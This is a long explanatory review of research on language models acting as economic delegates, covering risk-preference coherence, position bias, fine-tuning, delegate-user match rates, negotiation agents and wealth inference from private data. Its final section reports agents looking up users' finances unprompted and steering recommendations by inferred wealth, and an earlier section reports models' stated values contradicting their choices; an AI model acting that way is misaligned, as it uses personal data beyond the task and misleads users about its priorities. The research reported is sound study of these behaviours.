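Every model had a perfect score of 1 for monotonicity and continuity. Completeness was at least 0.96 for all but the two Llama models, and Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability on tokens that were not among the options. The next table shows the other scores and each model's estimated risk aversion.

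| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence | Risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
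| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

Transitivity matters because a delegate that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A could pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the portfolio it started with. Buchanan and Foster's text gives 0.957 as the lowest transitivity score, but their table has Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.857, so one in seven of its preference chains formed a cycle. Some of these cycles may be due to chance, since the researchers estimated Haiku's preferences from 25 answers per pair. But GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no cycles under the same procedure.

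The reflexivity score is twice the share of the less common letter. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 0.836 means that it split its answers about 58 to 42 between identical portfolios, while GPT-4o's 0.009 means that it gave the same letter more than 99% of the time. For independence, a score of 0.920 means that the odds between the original two portfolios changed by 17%, and Gemma 4's 0.122 means that they changed fifteenfold. A fifteenfold change would turn an even choice into one that the model makes the same way 94% of the time, even though the added portfolio was worse than both of the originals.

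A model can also score high on either test because it barely responds to the options. One that chose by coin flip would get full marks on both. Llama 3.1 8B, which has the best scores on both, chooses partly at random. Suppose one portfolio returns 12% with a standard deviation of 20%, and another returns 5% with a standard deviation of 30%. At a temperature of 1, Llama's fitted scores imply that it would choose the better portfolio only about 60% of the time. It still passes the monotonicity test, which requires only that the better option be the more likely choice. Stronger responses also lowered the independence score in Buchanan and Foster's training experiments. The score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 and then to 0.50 across three copies of this model, which they trained to have the same preferences but to respond to them with increasing strength.

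### How much return makes up for risk

To measure risk aversion, the researchers fitted a utility to each model's choices:

utility = μ − β × (σ² + μ²)

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, and β is the risk aversion in the table. A β of 0 means that only the return matters. All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B, a nearly fourfold range.

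Suppose a model must choose between a portfolio with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15%, and one with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%. The second portfolio adds 4 to μ and 739 to the term in brackets, so the model should choose it only if the model's β is below 4 / 739, or about 0.0054. GPT-4o mini would therefore choose the riskier portfolio and GPT-4o the safer one, although both models come from OpenAI.

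The fitted utility explains most of the variation in the open-weight models' scores, which is evidence that the scores reflect a disposition. But two rewordings of the prompt changed some of the estimates substantially. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050. Ministral's fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under both rewordings, so the fourfold range in β partly reflects the original wording. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015 in a more compact layout, which would make the model almost indifferent to risk, so its original figure looks like an artefact.

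Gemma 4's caution is more stable, but it could still be a guess at what a typical investor would choose, since the prompt refers to "your annual financial portfolio" and describes no user. Telling a guess from a preference would require asking the same questions with descriptions of cautious and bold users.

### When the order of the options decides

Buchanan and Foster corrected for position bias by asking each question twice with the portfolios swapped. Suppose that the better portfolio's score is truly 0.4 higher, and that first place adds 1.0 to the score of whatever stands there. When the better portfolio comes first, its lead is 1.4 and the model picks it 80% of the time. When it comes second, its lead is 0.4 − 1.0 = −0.6 and the model picks it 35% of the time. The average of the two leads is

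(1.4 − 0.6) / 2 = 0.4

This recovers the true gap if the bonus for being listed first is the same in both orders. With a gap of 0.4, the model would pick the better portfolio 60% of the time.

The correction helps researchers but not users, whose delegate sees the options in only one order. At a temperature of 0, the delegate in this example would take whichever portfolio came first. Sellers choose the order in which their products appear, so they could benefit from this.

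Buchanan and Foster's appendix contradicts the claim in their main text that position bias matters only when the portfolios are identical and therefore has no economic consequence. For the seven open-weight models, they counted how often a model chose the same list position after the two portfolios were swapped, so that position rather than content determined its choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better, but it happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios were about equally good.

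Mistakes between options that the model values almost equally do little harm if the user shares its preferences, but she may not. The choice above between the 6% and 10% portfolios is almost a tie for Llama 3.1 70B, so it would take whichever came first. For a cautious user with a β of 0.01, the riskier portfolio is worse by the equivalent of about 3.4 percentage points of return.

In the same terms, listing a portfolio first had the same effect as adding about 3.6 percentage points of return for Llama 3.1 70B and 4.5 for Llama 3.1 8B. For Gemma 4, listing a portfolio second had the same effect as adding only 0.4 points. Gemma 4 had the lowest reflexivity score, yet position determined only 4% of its choices between return and risk, the lowest rate of the seven models. Its scores vary so much between portfolios that this small effect settles every tie but rarely changes other choices. The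 reflexivity test alone would therefore be a poor guide to choosing a delegate.

When the researchers had four models reason before answering, an option's position became more important relative to its return. For Llama 3.1 8B, the value of being listed first rose from 4.5 to about 14 percentage points, and Qwen3 8B switched from favouring the first option to favouring the second.

### Training a model to take a chosen amount of risk

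A developer can try to replace a model's default risk attitude by fine-tuning, which means training the model further to adjust its weights. Buchanan and Foster chose a target β for Llama 3.1 8B and calculated the gap there should be between the scores of the two letters for each pair of portfolios. They then adjusted the weights until the model's gaps came close to these targets. They meant one version to be nearly indifferent to risk and the other to be moderately averse to it.

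On portfolios outside the training data, the first version had a β of 0.000087 against a target of 0.0001, and the second had a β of 0.00456 against a target of 0.0045. The paper says both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. Intervals calculated from its standard errors narrowly exclude both targets, but the differences are far too small to matter to an investor.

Training on these gaps alone did not make the choices reliably stable. An earlier version of the near-indifferent model reached its target β but scored only 0.61 for reflexivity and 0.36 for independence. The researchers had to add separate penalties for responding to order or to a worse third option, which raised the scores to 0.99 and 0.95.

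The result is good evidence that a model's preferences can be set deliberately, at least for one kind of question. The test used the same question format as the training, so it doesn't show whether the model would be equally cautious about buying insurance. Matching a model to a user also requires knowing the user's β, which few people could state.

### Dividing money and waiting for a job

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, studied ten open-weight models in a game about sharing money. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot. If B accepts, they split the pot as offered, and if B refuses, A keeps everything. Player A should therefore offer nothing if A cares only about money.

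Most models offered close to half in at least some versions, and the size of the pot made almost no difference. But some models' offers varied greatly with the role they were given. The table shows the approximate share offered when the model advised Player A, when it played Player A from a third-person description, and when the prompt addressed it directly as a player.

| Model | Adviser | Player, third person | Player, first person |
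|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 54% | 51% |

An adviser is supposed to keep her client's money for the client, so the change in Scout and the Mistral models may reflect a sensible guess about what each role requires. The change also means that how these models play for themselves doesn't show how they would act for a user. Phi 4 and OLMo 2 would give away half of the money in either role, even when it belongs to a client who gets nothing in return.

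Cook and colleagues then rewrote the game as a currency trade. A trader can offer a buyer a discount, and keeps the full value if the buyer refuses. The payoffs are the same, but offers generally moved towards zero, and the two Llama 4 models' offers fell to zero. The shift may still be coherent, because a discount for an institutional buyer is not much like a gift to another person. In experiments the paper cites, people also give less when the recipient is more distant or anonymous.

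The models' explanations are stronger evidence that the format produced some of the answers. Phi 4 justified offering 40% partly by saying that offers of 40% to 50% are usually accepted. Acceptance matters in the better-known ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing, but here Player A loses nothing if the offer is refused. Gemma 3 defended its tiny offers with the same irrelevant argument, saying that the other player would accept something rather than nothing. A model's explanation may not match what produced its answer, but both models seem to have answered as if they were playing the ultimatum game.

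Preferences were harder to identify in a second task. Each model played an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and one wage offer a day, and must decide whether to take the job permanently or wait for a better offer. The larger models usually had a clear wage above which they accepted, while the smallest, Mistral v0.3, accepted almost anything. Nearly all the models sometimes took jobs that paid less than the benefit.

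The discount factors implied by these choices averaged between 0.2 and 0.8 a day. Even at 0.8, $100 tomorrow would be worth only $80 today, whereas the models' answers in *Artificial Finance* treated $100 today as equal to about $105 in a year. The two studies used different models, but a gap this large suggests that the job-search models miscalculated the benefit of waiting. When a problem is hard, a calculation error can look like a preference. Wording also mattered, since Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor was 0.46 higher when the prompt described a job search than when it described the sale of a financial asset.

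### What a price suggests about everything else

A model's response to price may seem odd because of what the model assumes about the rest of the situation. Gui and Toubia (2023) warn researchers who use models as survey respondents about this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. In the 2025 version of the paper, they asked GPT-4o mini and about 1,000 Americans whether they would buy each of 40 supermarket products at prices from zero to twice the normal level.

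People bought less as the price rose, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero. To find out why, they had the model fill in details missing from the prompt. At higher prices, it filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for the competing product and a later expiry date for the food. A low price therefore did not look like much of a bargain, because it came with a cheaper competing product and an earlier expiry date.

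Adding demographic details to the prompt improved the results but did not solve the problem. Stating the competitor's price had the side effect of making the model consider something that shoppers often ignore. Telling the model about the experiment, including how the price varied, worked better and improved the results for every model tested. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) likewise argues that an experiment simulated with a language model is really an observational study, in which other things change along with the factor of interest.

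This problem could also affect the hotel and travel studies, since they varied prices without explaining why. It is probably less serious there because those studies gave the model competing options side by side, which left fewer details for it to fill in.

A delegate can learn something useful from a price. Yogurt at a quarter of its usual price may well be close to its expiry date. But the delegate can check the date, and it shouldn't reject a genuine sale because of a defect it has only imagined.

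### What models say and what they choose

A user might try to learn an assistant's priorities by asking about them. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) distinguishes a model's stated preferences, the principles it gives in answer to general questions, from its revealed preferences, the choices it makes in detailed scenarios.

The values a model states can differ greatly from those its choices imply. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compared how GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked values such as privacy and truthfulness when asked directly with the rankings implied by their choices in dilemmas. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones, the correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked, but it came first in their choices. Their choices were also more consistent than their statements, which suggests that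 an assistant's choices are more informative than its stated preferences. The gap may depend on how researchers ask, which *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines.

Choices in a written dilemma have no consequences for the model either. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead made 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose, and found that all 20 had similar preferences. One model's accidental response to a format would not easily explain this agreement. It could come from similar dispositions or from similar predictions of what users want, since developers train their models on much the same text. None of this work compares a model's stated willingness to pay with the price implied by its purchases, and a user would need that comparison.

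### Coherent and wrong, unstable and right

A model can pass every coherence test and still be a bad delegate. The fine-tuned Llama that is almost indifferent to risk has the highest independence score in the study and no cycles in its preferences. It would favour a return of 9% with a standard deviation of 55% over a return of 8% with a standard deviation of 10%. That is a very bad choice for a retiree who lives on her savings, and because the model is consistent, it would keep making it.

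An unstable model can still choose well when one option is clearly better. Several of the models that almost always gave the same letter for identical portfolios still favoured the better portfolio in every clear case, whatever the order. A user who delegates only choices with large and obvious differences may never notice the instability. But differences that are obvious to the user are sometimes not obvious to the model, as the refusals of free money in the waiting-room study show.

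One objection to all these tests is that people fail them too. Adding a poor third option can make one of the other two more attractive to shoppers (the decoy effect), and people demand more to give up a mug than they would pay for it. Buchanan and Foster had no human participants, so their scores can't show that models are less coherent than people. A few older or smaller models have been compared directly with people, and they did worse. Restating prices reduced GPT-3.5's consistency more than people's, and GPT-4o mini responded oddly to supermarket prices, while people responded normally.

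Even if models and people were equally inconsistent, delegating choices to a model could change the overall result. Shoppers make different mistakes, some of which cancel out across a market, whereas a popular model could push all its users' choices in the same direction. But a model's inconsistency is easier to detect. Someone who has just chosen A will probably remember it when she sees the same pair in reverse, whereas a developer can show a model each order in a separate session. If the answers conflict, the model has no clear preference to act on.

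## Experiments that check the model against the person it acts for

The most direct way to test whether a delegate chooses as a particular user would is to follow that user. She makes some choices, instructs the delegate, and then faces new choices that the delegate also makes for her. Because she provides both the information the delegate uses and the correct answers, researchers don't have to invent a persona or purchase history, or assume that she resembles the average hotel guest. Surveys show only what people want on average, and coherence tests show only whether a model contradicts itself.

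Ellis and Huang ran a test of this kind with 267 American adults between February and April 2026. Each participant chose between 13 pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. Participants could look back at their choices as they wrote, and had to spend at least a minute writing. Ellis and Huang used Claude Opus 4.5 to set up two delegates for each participant, one given only the participant's choices and the other given only the instructions. Finally, each participant chose between 13 new pairs, and Ellis and Huang calculated how often each delegate's choices matched the participant's.

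The subjects had good reason to take each step seriously. Each received $5 for taking part, plus the winnings from one lottery taken either from her own later choices or from the choices a delegate had made for her. Total earnings averaged $12. Subjects did not know that their later choices would be used to judge the delegates, so they had no reason to make those choices match their instructions.

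Like most of this research, the test treats whatever the subject chose as correct, even if she misread a pair.

### What a match rate of 74% is worth

| Information about the subject | Average match rate |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Her choices on two easy pairs | 68% |
| Her own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| Her 13 choices, with an economic model instead of Claude | 75% |

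The 65% that Claude scored without knowing anything about the subject is a fairer baseline than the 50% that guessing would score. More than half of the delegate's advantage over guessing therefore comes from knowing what people in general prefer. The subject's 13 choices added nine percentage points, and her instructions added six.

Some of the new pairs were easy because one lottery was better in every respect or paid much more on average. The delegate that had the subject's choices was right on 99% of these and about 70% of the other 11 pairs. The 70% figure is a better guide to how it would do on decisions where people disagree.

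The economic model in the last row fits a measure of risk aversion to the subject's choices and allows for random errors. It did as well as Claude, and the two made the same prediction 80% of the time. A more elaborate economic model gave similar results. This suggests that the limit on accuracy is how much 13 choices can reveal, or how predictable people are, rather than Claude's ability to use the information.

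No delegate could reach 100%, because people sometimes answer the same question differently on different occasions. Suppose that a person picks her favoured lottery with probability p each time she sees a pair. If she sees it twice, the chance that she gives the same answer both times is

r = p² + (1 − p)²

The best possible delegate would always predict the option the person chooses most often, and would be right with probability p, the probability that she chooses that option. If people repeated 75% of their choices, p would be about 85%, so a match rate of 74% would leave clear room for improvement. If they repeated only 62%, no delegate could do better than 74%.

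The paper's main text doesn't report how often participants repeat their own choices, and the experiment couldn't have measured this because none of the new pairs exactly repeated an old one. But Ellis and Huang took five of their first 13 pairs from a 2017 study by Agranov and Ortoleva on people choosing differently when a question is repeated, so the highest rate at which a model could match a person's choices is probably well below 100% for the harder pairs.

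### What people leave out of their instructions

Claude's instructions had a match rate of 73%, which shows that words can convey these preferences almost as well as the choices themselves. Claude had the same 13 choices and the same directions as the subject, but its instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People used the words "highest" and "chance" five times as often as Claude did, and Claude used "expected" and "value" seven times as often as people did. A delegate needs to know how much prize money a user would give up for a higher chance of winning, and a user who asks for the highest chance hasn't specified that.

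The more closely people's instructions resembled Claude's, the more similar the resulting predictions were. But this resemblance explains only about 2% of the variation, so it adds little evidence.

An assistant could therefore draft a description of its user from a few of her choices and let her correct it. How well this works depends on which model writes the description. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with GPT-5.4, the main results were similar, but the instructions GPT wrote reached only 71%, no better than those people wrote themselves. GPT reached 74% when it followed instructions Claude had written, so its weakness was in describing the preferences rather than acting on them.

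Two past choices worked as well as the subject's own instructions, provided they came from the harder pairs. Nearly everyone answers the easy pairs the same way, so you learn little about an individual from them. The same would apply to an assistant learning what its user's time is worth. If an hour is worth €5 to Ana and €25 to Ben, both would refuse to wait an hour for €1 and agree to wait for €100. Asking about €15 would distinguish them, because only Ana would accept.

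Claude's predictions from the choices and from the instructions differed in 25% of cases. The average gap of 3.4 points between the two match rates implies that the prediction from the choices was right in about 57% of these conflicts. But when Claude had both kinds of information, it followed the instructions in 67% of them. GPT-5.4 followed the instructions in 49% of its own conflicts.

Claude's tendency to give a user's written instructions more weight than her past choices may reduce its accuracy somewhat, but she has reason to want it. She may have written an instruction because she wants to stop choosing as she did before. If her assistant gave more weight to her old choices, she would have no simple way to change its behaviour.

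### The same goal in different words

Each subject in the lottery experiment wanted something different, so it is hard to measure how much of the variation between delegates came from skill at writing instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (December 2025), Imas, Lee and Misra avoided this problem by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would negotiate the price of a used 2020 Toyota Camry, and earned a bonus based on how well their agents did.

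The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could otherwise pay a dealer $22,000, so any price in between left both better off. At $19,500, for example, the buyer gained $2,500 and the seller $1,500. If they failed to agree, neither gained anything. Every participant wrote instructions for both roles, saw examples of good and bad instructions, and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked.

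The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people who negotiated directly. Imas and colleagues found that participants' measured traits explained about 17% of the variation in outcomes, while the text of their instructions, converted into numbers for the analysis, explained 63%. Switching to better models made little difference. In seminar notes also titled *Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky (2026) adds that people negotiating directly most often reached an even split, and that a gap between men and women in those negotiations reversed when agents negotiated.

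Imas and colleagues use the term "machine fluency" for the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goals. Everyone here had the simple goal of getting as much money as possible, yet people differed greatly in how well they instructed their agents. But negotiation also requires a strategy, so the 63% includes differences in strategy as well as in the clarity of instructions. The gaps between users might be smaller when they only want a refund offer accepted or refused, because that doesn't require a strategy.

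Tough instructions can backfire too. MIT Sloan describes a February 2025 competition between negotiating agents in which participants refined their instructions in practice sessions. Agents that were cold or ruthless tended to do worse.

### Preferences that are hard to learn

Some people's choices are harder to predict because they don't follow the standard theory of choice under risk. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40. If both chances shrink to a quarter of their size, she faces a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $40. Expected utility theory, in which people weigh the utility u of each prize by its probability, requires her to prefer the $30 again, because

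u(30) > 0.8 × u(40) implies 0.25 × u(30) > 0.2 × u(40)

Many people switch to the $40. Ellis and Huang tested for this reversal and related ones, which economists associate with Maurice Allais, and counted between zero and four per subject. Their regression implies that the match rate from written instructions falls from about 77% for subjects with no reversals to 61% for those with four. The match rate from past choices falls less, from 78% to 68%.

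Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more reversals have more complicated preferences, which are harder to put into words but still show up in choices. Carelessness could also produce reversals and make people hard to predict, but it doesn't easily explain on its own why the instructions did worse, because careless choices would mislead a delegate that learns from them.

In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, which first appeared in 2024 under another title, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) tested whether more data would help such users, with up to 125 past choices. They simulated the users so they would know the correct recommendations exactly. Each simulated user divided a budget of 100 between two assets. Exactly one asset would pay out, and each was equally likely to do so. GPT-5 and then-current versions of Gemini and Claude read the user's past choices and recommended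 how to divide the budget at 25 new pairs of prices.

The simulated users valued each division by the formula

value = w × u(better payout) + (1 − w) × u(worse payout), where w = 1 / (2 + d)

The shape of u captures ordinary risk aversion, and d measures disappointment aversion, the extra weight on the worse payout. At d = 0 both payouts count equally, and at d = 0.9 the worse one gets 66% of the total weight.

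With five past choices, GPT-5's recommendations for a typical user were within 5% of the ideal on average, and they were no better with 125. With more choices, GPT-5 moved closer to this user's risk aversion but still recommended as if d were zero. The next table shows how this mistake would affect users with typical risk aversion (0.45 in the researchers' formula for u) if one asset costs 5 per unit and the other costs 10.

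| User's disappointment aversion | Ideal payout from the cheap asset | Ideal payout from the expensive asset |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 13.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

In an earlier experiment with people, the median d was about 0.12, so treating a typical user's d as zero would harm her little. Someone with a d of 0.9 wants nearly the same payout whichever asset pays, and a delegate that ignored this would leave her with 3.0 half the time. GPT-5 learned something about users this extreme, but it made little progress across most of the range of lower d values.

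The failures were worse with very little data. When shown a single past choice by some users with low risk aversion, GPT-5 recommended putting nearly the whole budget into the more expensive asset over a wide range of prices. Both assets were equally likely to pay, so buying the cheaper one would have given the user a larger payout. Kim and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was imitating the pattern in the data. This resembles the hotel experiment, where three expensive past choices made models almost ignore the price.

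The other models did better on some of these users. Gemini improved mainly for people with high disappointment aversion, and Claude improved for most types. Three standard machine-learning methods improved consistently with more data. With the best of them, support vector regression, the user's loss after 125 choices was usually less than a twentieth of her loss after five. GPT-5 therefore failed to extract information that the choices contained.

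The simulated users give the conventional methods an advantage, because these users never make mistakes and their choices all have the same format. A real user's records would mix flights, groceries and cancelled bookings. A language model can read such records directly, but the conventional methods need them prepared first. Still, the economic model also matched Claude on real people's lottery choices. A developer with clean records of similar decisions could use a statistical model to estimate the user's valuation and a language model to handle the conversation.

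### Whether users can tell a good delegate from a bad one

Before the final round of lotteries, Ellis and Huang's subjects picked which of the two delegates would act for them. The delegate given their choices was more accurate for 46% of subjects, the one given their instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for 27%. Among subjects without a tie, 56% had picked the more accurate delegate, which is not significantly better than chance.

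This result is weaker evidence of bad judgement than it seems. The two delegates disagreed on only about three of the 13 questions per subject, so a single question often decided which of them did better. If every subject had the same 25% chance of a conflict on each question, and the choice-based delegate was right in 57% of conflicts on average, luck alone would have put that delegate ahead for about 49% of subjects and the instruction-based one ahead for 29%, with ties for the other 22%. The actual split is close to this, and subjects could not have predicted which delegate would be lucky.

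The subjects' beliefs are better evidence, because averages over a group depend less on luck. Subjects who picked the delegate that had their instructions expected it to be more accurate than the other, but on average it was less accurate. Those who picked the delegate that had their choices were right that it was better but greatly overestimated the difference. Overall, 82% picked a delegate they expected to do at least as well as the other, so most chose sensibly given their mistaken beliefs.

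Users also failed to notice differences between models in Anthropic's *Project Deal*, which recruited 69 employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices, and their agents then traded real belongings. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, in two of the four versions of the market each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

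Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace* reports that people whose agents ran on Haiku got worse deals but didn't seem to realize it. A participant saw the price her agent got but not the price another agent would have got, so she had little to judge it by. If employees of the company that makes both models couldn't tell, ordinary users probably can't either.

People can also be too reluctant to delegate. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a bargaining experiment with 243 participants, people preferred an AI adviser, yet groups earned the most when an autonomous delegate acted for them.

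### From lotteries to books and waiting rooms

A lottery is unusually easy to describe to a delegate because everything relevant about it is a number. Ellis and Huang even gave their subjects summary statistics, such as the average payment and the chance of the top prize. A hotel room has many more features, some of which the user won't think of until they cause a problem. Ellis and Huang expect preferences to be harder to put into words when there are more features to weigh, and they suggest studying such choices in future research.

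Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested a more everyday preference, taste in books. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded books for them. To check how well the agents represented them, Anthropic had the participants rank ten books and compared each ranking with the agent's. The two rankings put 61% of pairs of books in the same order.

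Ten books make 45 pairs, so the average agent ranked about 27 correctly, compared with the 22 or 23 expected from guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent that is wrong about four pairs in ten would often get its user the less preferred of two books. The company attributes the market's shortcomings mostly to what the agents didn't know about their users rather than to how they traded. Without a figure for agents that had no conversation, it is unclear how much the five-minute conversation contributed.

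The choices about books and lotteries didn't involve comfort, and none of these experiments had people decide how much discomfort they would accept for money and then checked whether a delegate would decide the same way. Lottery results may be a poor guide, since someone who is cautious with money isn't necessarily impatient in a queue. Purchase histories might not help much either, since what a user pays for comfort may be a poor predictor of how much money she would accept to give it up.

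Researchers could run the missing experiment with the waiting-room question. Participants would choose between leaving at once and staying another hour for payments from €0 to €30, and the experimenters would carry out one of those choices. A language model given each person's instructions or earlier choices would respond to the same offers.

Such an experiment could also measure the cost of each delegate's mistakes in euros, which a match rate leaves out. If Ben's hour is worth €25 to him, accepting €24 costs him €1 and accepting €2 costs him €23, but each counts as one mismatch. The researchers could calculate these costs by using participants' choices at different payments to estimate roughly what an hour is worth to each of them.

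## Agents that infer the user's wealth from private data

The delegates in the lottery and book experiments knew only what people had chosen or told them. An assistant with access to a user's inbox may also see her tax return, her work schedule and letters from her landlord. These show how much money she has, and the assistant may infer from that how much comfort she wants to buy, even though they contain nothing about how she likes to travel.

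Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) measured how much a user's private data changes an agent's recommendations in *Et Tu, Brute?*, a preprint from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University that covers 13 models and about 325,000 runs. Sellers sometimes use personal data to charge customers different prices, which the US Federal Trade Commission calls surveillance pricing. In this study, the prices stay the same, but the buyer's own agent changes which options the buyer sees.

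### Thirty-two users called Alex

In each run, an agent receives a request, searches a catalogue of 200 options and recommends five. One catalogue has flights from Denver to Chicago for $91 to $883. Another has health insurance plans in Colorado for $85 to $1,350 a month. The third has doctoral programmes in computer science, which range from paying the student $20,000 a year to costing her $61,000.

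Every user is invented and called Alex. The users differ in their finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood, each of which is either favourable or unfavourable, which makes 32 combinations. Sixteen users are wealthy and 16 are poor, and each wealthy user has a poor counterpart who is identical in the other four respects.

Each request combines one of five remarks, such as "I need to make a decision soon", with one of four goals. For flights, the goals are any flight, the cheapest, the most comfortable, and one under $200. None of the requests reveals the user's wealth.

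The agents had 14 levels of access to personal data. At one level they had no information about the user, and at another the full profile was in their instructions. At six levels they had a tool for looking up the user's five attributes, with either all of them available or one blocked. At the last six they had an inbox of ten emails, of which they could open none, two, four, six, eight or all. The inbox had two emails about each attribute, and each email had the same subject line in its favourable and unfavourable versions. For example, the email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" shows capital gains of $847,000 for a wealthy Alex and wages of $31,400 for a poor one.

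The main measure is what Priyanshu and colleagues call the discrimination gap:

gap = mean price recommended to wealthy users − mean price recommended to poor users

The price for each run is the average price of the five flights on the list. A gap of $100 could therefore mean that all five flights cost $100 more, or that one costs $500 more and the rest cost the same.

### Larger gaps in larger models

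Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users in every catalogue for which they gave usable answers. The table shows the price gaps in dollars, averaged over all four goals. The first two columns of figures cover the tests in which the agent could look up the whole profile.

| Model | Flights | Insurance, per month | Flights, finances blocked | Flights, two emails | Flights, whole inbox |
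|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92 | 122 | −1 | 149 | 41 |
| GPT-5 | 107 | 191 | −11 | 68 | 23 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74 | 124 | 9 | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-5-nano | 13 | 56 | −2 | 13 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 198 | 284 | 4 | 248 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 176 | 151 | 1 | 220 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 141 | 158 | −2 | 94 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 177 | 217 | 17 | 175 | 91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 145 | unreliable | −4 | 146 | 43 |
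| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 112 | unreliable | 8 | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 141 | 133 | 10 | 80 | 87 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 138 | 195 | −5 | −2 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 14 | 17 | 6 | −16 | −14 |

Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps for flights ($198) and insurance ($284 a month). Two Gemini models have no reliable insurance figure because they often recommended plans that were not in the catalogue. Qwen3.5 35B had the largest reliable gap for doctoral programmes, about $3,800 a year.

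Within the GPT-5, Claude and Qwen families, larger models had larger flight gaps. The smallest models had small gaps for different reasons. Qwen3.5 2B looked up the user's finances in only 30% of runs, so it usually had no financial data to use. GPT-5-nano looked them up in 87% of runs but hardly used them, which shows that an agent can read financial data with little effect on its recommendations. The other 11 models looked up the user's finances in at least 93% of runs, though the task didn't require it.

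Priyanshu and colleagues also compared these results with those of an agent that had no user data. On average, personal data raised the price of recommended flights by $85 for wealthy users and lowered it by $51 for poor users. For insurance, it raised the price by $172 a month for wealthy users and lowered it by only $14 for poor users, a change within the margin of error. The agents may already have favoured cheap options when they knew nothing about the user, leaving little room to go lower. If so, poor users would gain little by sharing their data, and wealthy users would lose the cheap recommendations they would get without sharing it.

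### Hiding some of the data

Blocking the financial data nearly closed the gap for every model, leaving differences of between −$11 and $17 on flights. But the design almost guarantees this result, because the wealthy and poor users differ only in their finances. When those are hidden, the agent sees two identical users, so only chance can make its recommendations differ.

Blocking any of the other attributes left most of the gap and sometimes widened it. When the agents couldn't see employment, the insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month for GPT-5.5 and from $284 to $317 for Claude Opus 4.8. A likely reason is that half of the wealthy users have entry-level or hourly jobs. Hiding the job removes a detail that conflicts with their bank balance, so the agents give the balance more weight.

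Priyanshu and colleagues warn that agents can work out a person's wealth from related details, such as her job or postcode, even if she hides her income. This is plausible for real people, whose jobs, homes and savings tend to be correlated. Their experiment can't demonstrate it, though, because the five attributes are uncorrelated among the 32 users. A real user who blocked access to her bank records might therefore get less protection than the table suggests.

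The inbox results show more directly that agents can infer wealth. No model had a statistically significant gap when it could see only the subject lines. After reading the whole inbox, the models' flight gaps averaged about a third of those with the full profile. But several gaps were larger after two emails than after ten, and Claude Opus 4.8's reached $248. When limited to two emails, Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails in 97% of runs. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that reading more emails dilutes the information about wealth.

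In this study, an agent that reads further often finds contradictions. A user with large capital gains may also have emails about shift work or subsidized housing. Few wealthy people have an inbox like that, so reading more of a real user's inbox would probably confirm the agent's first impression.

### The case for treating wealthy users differently

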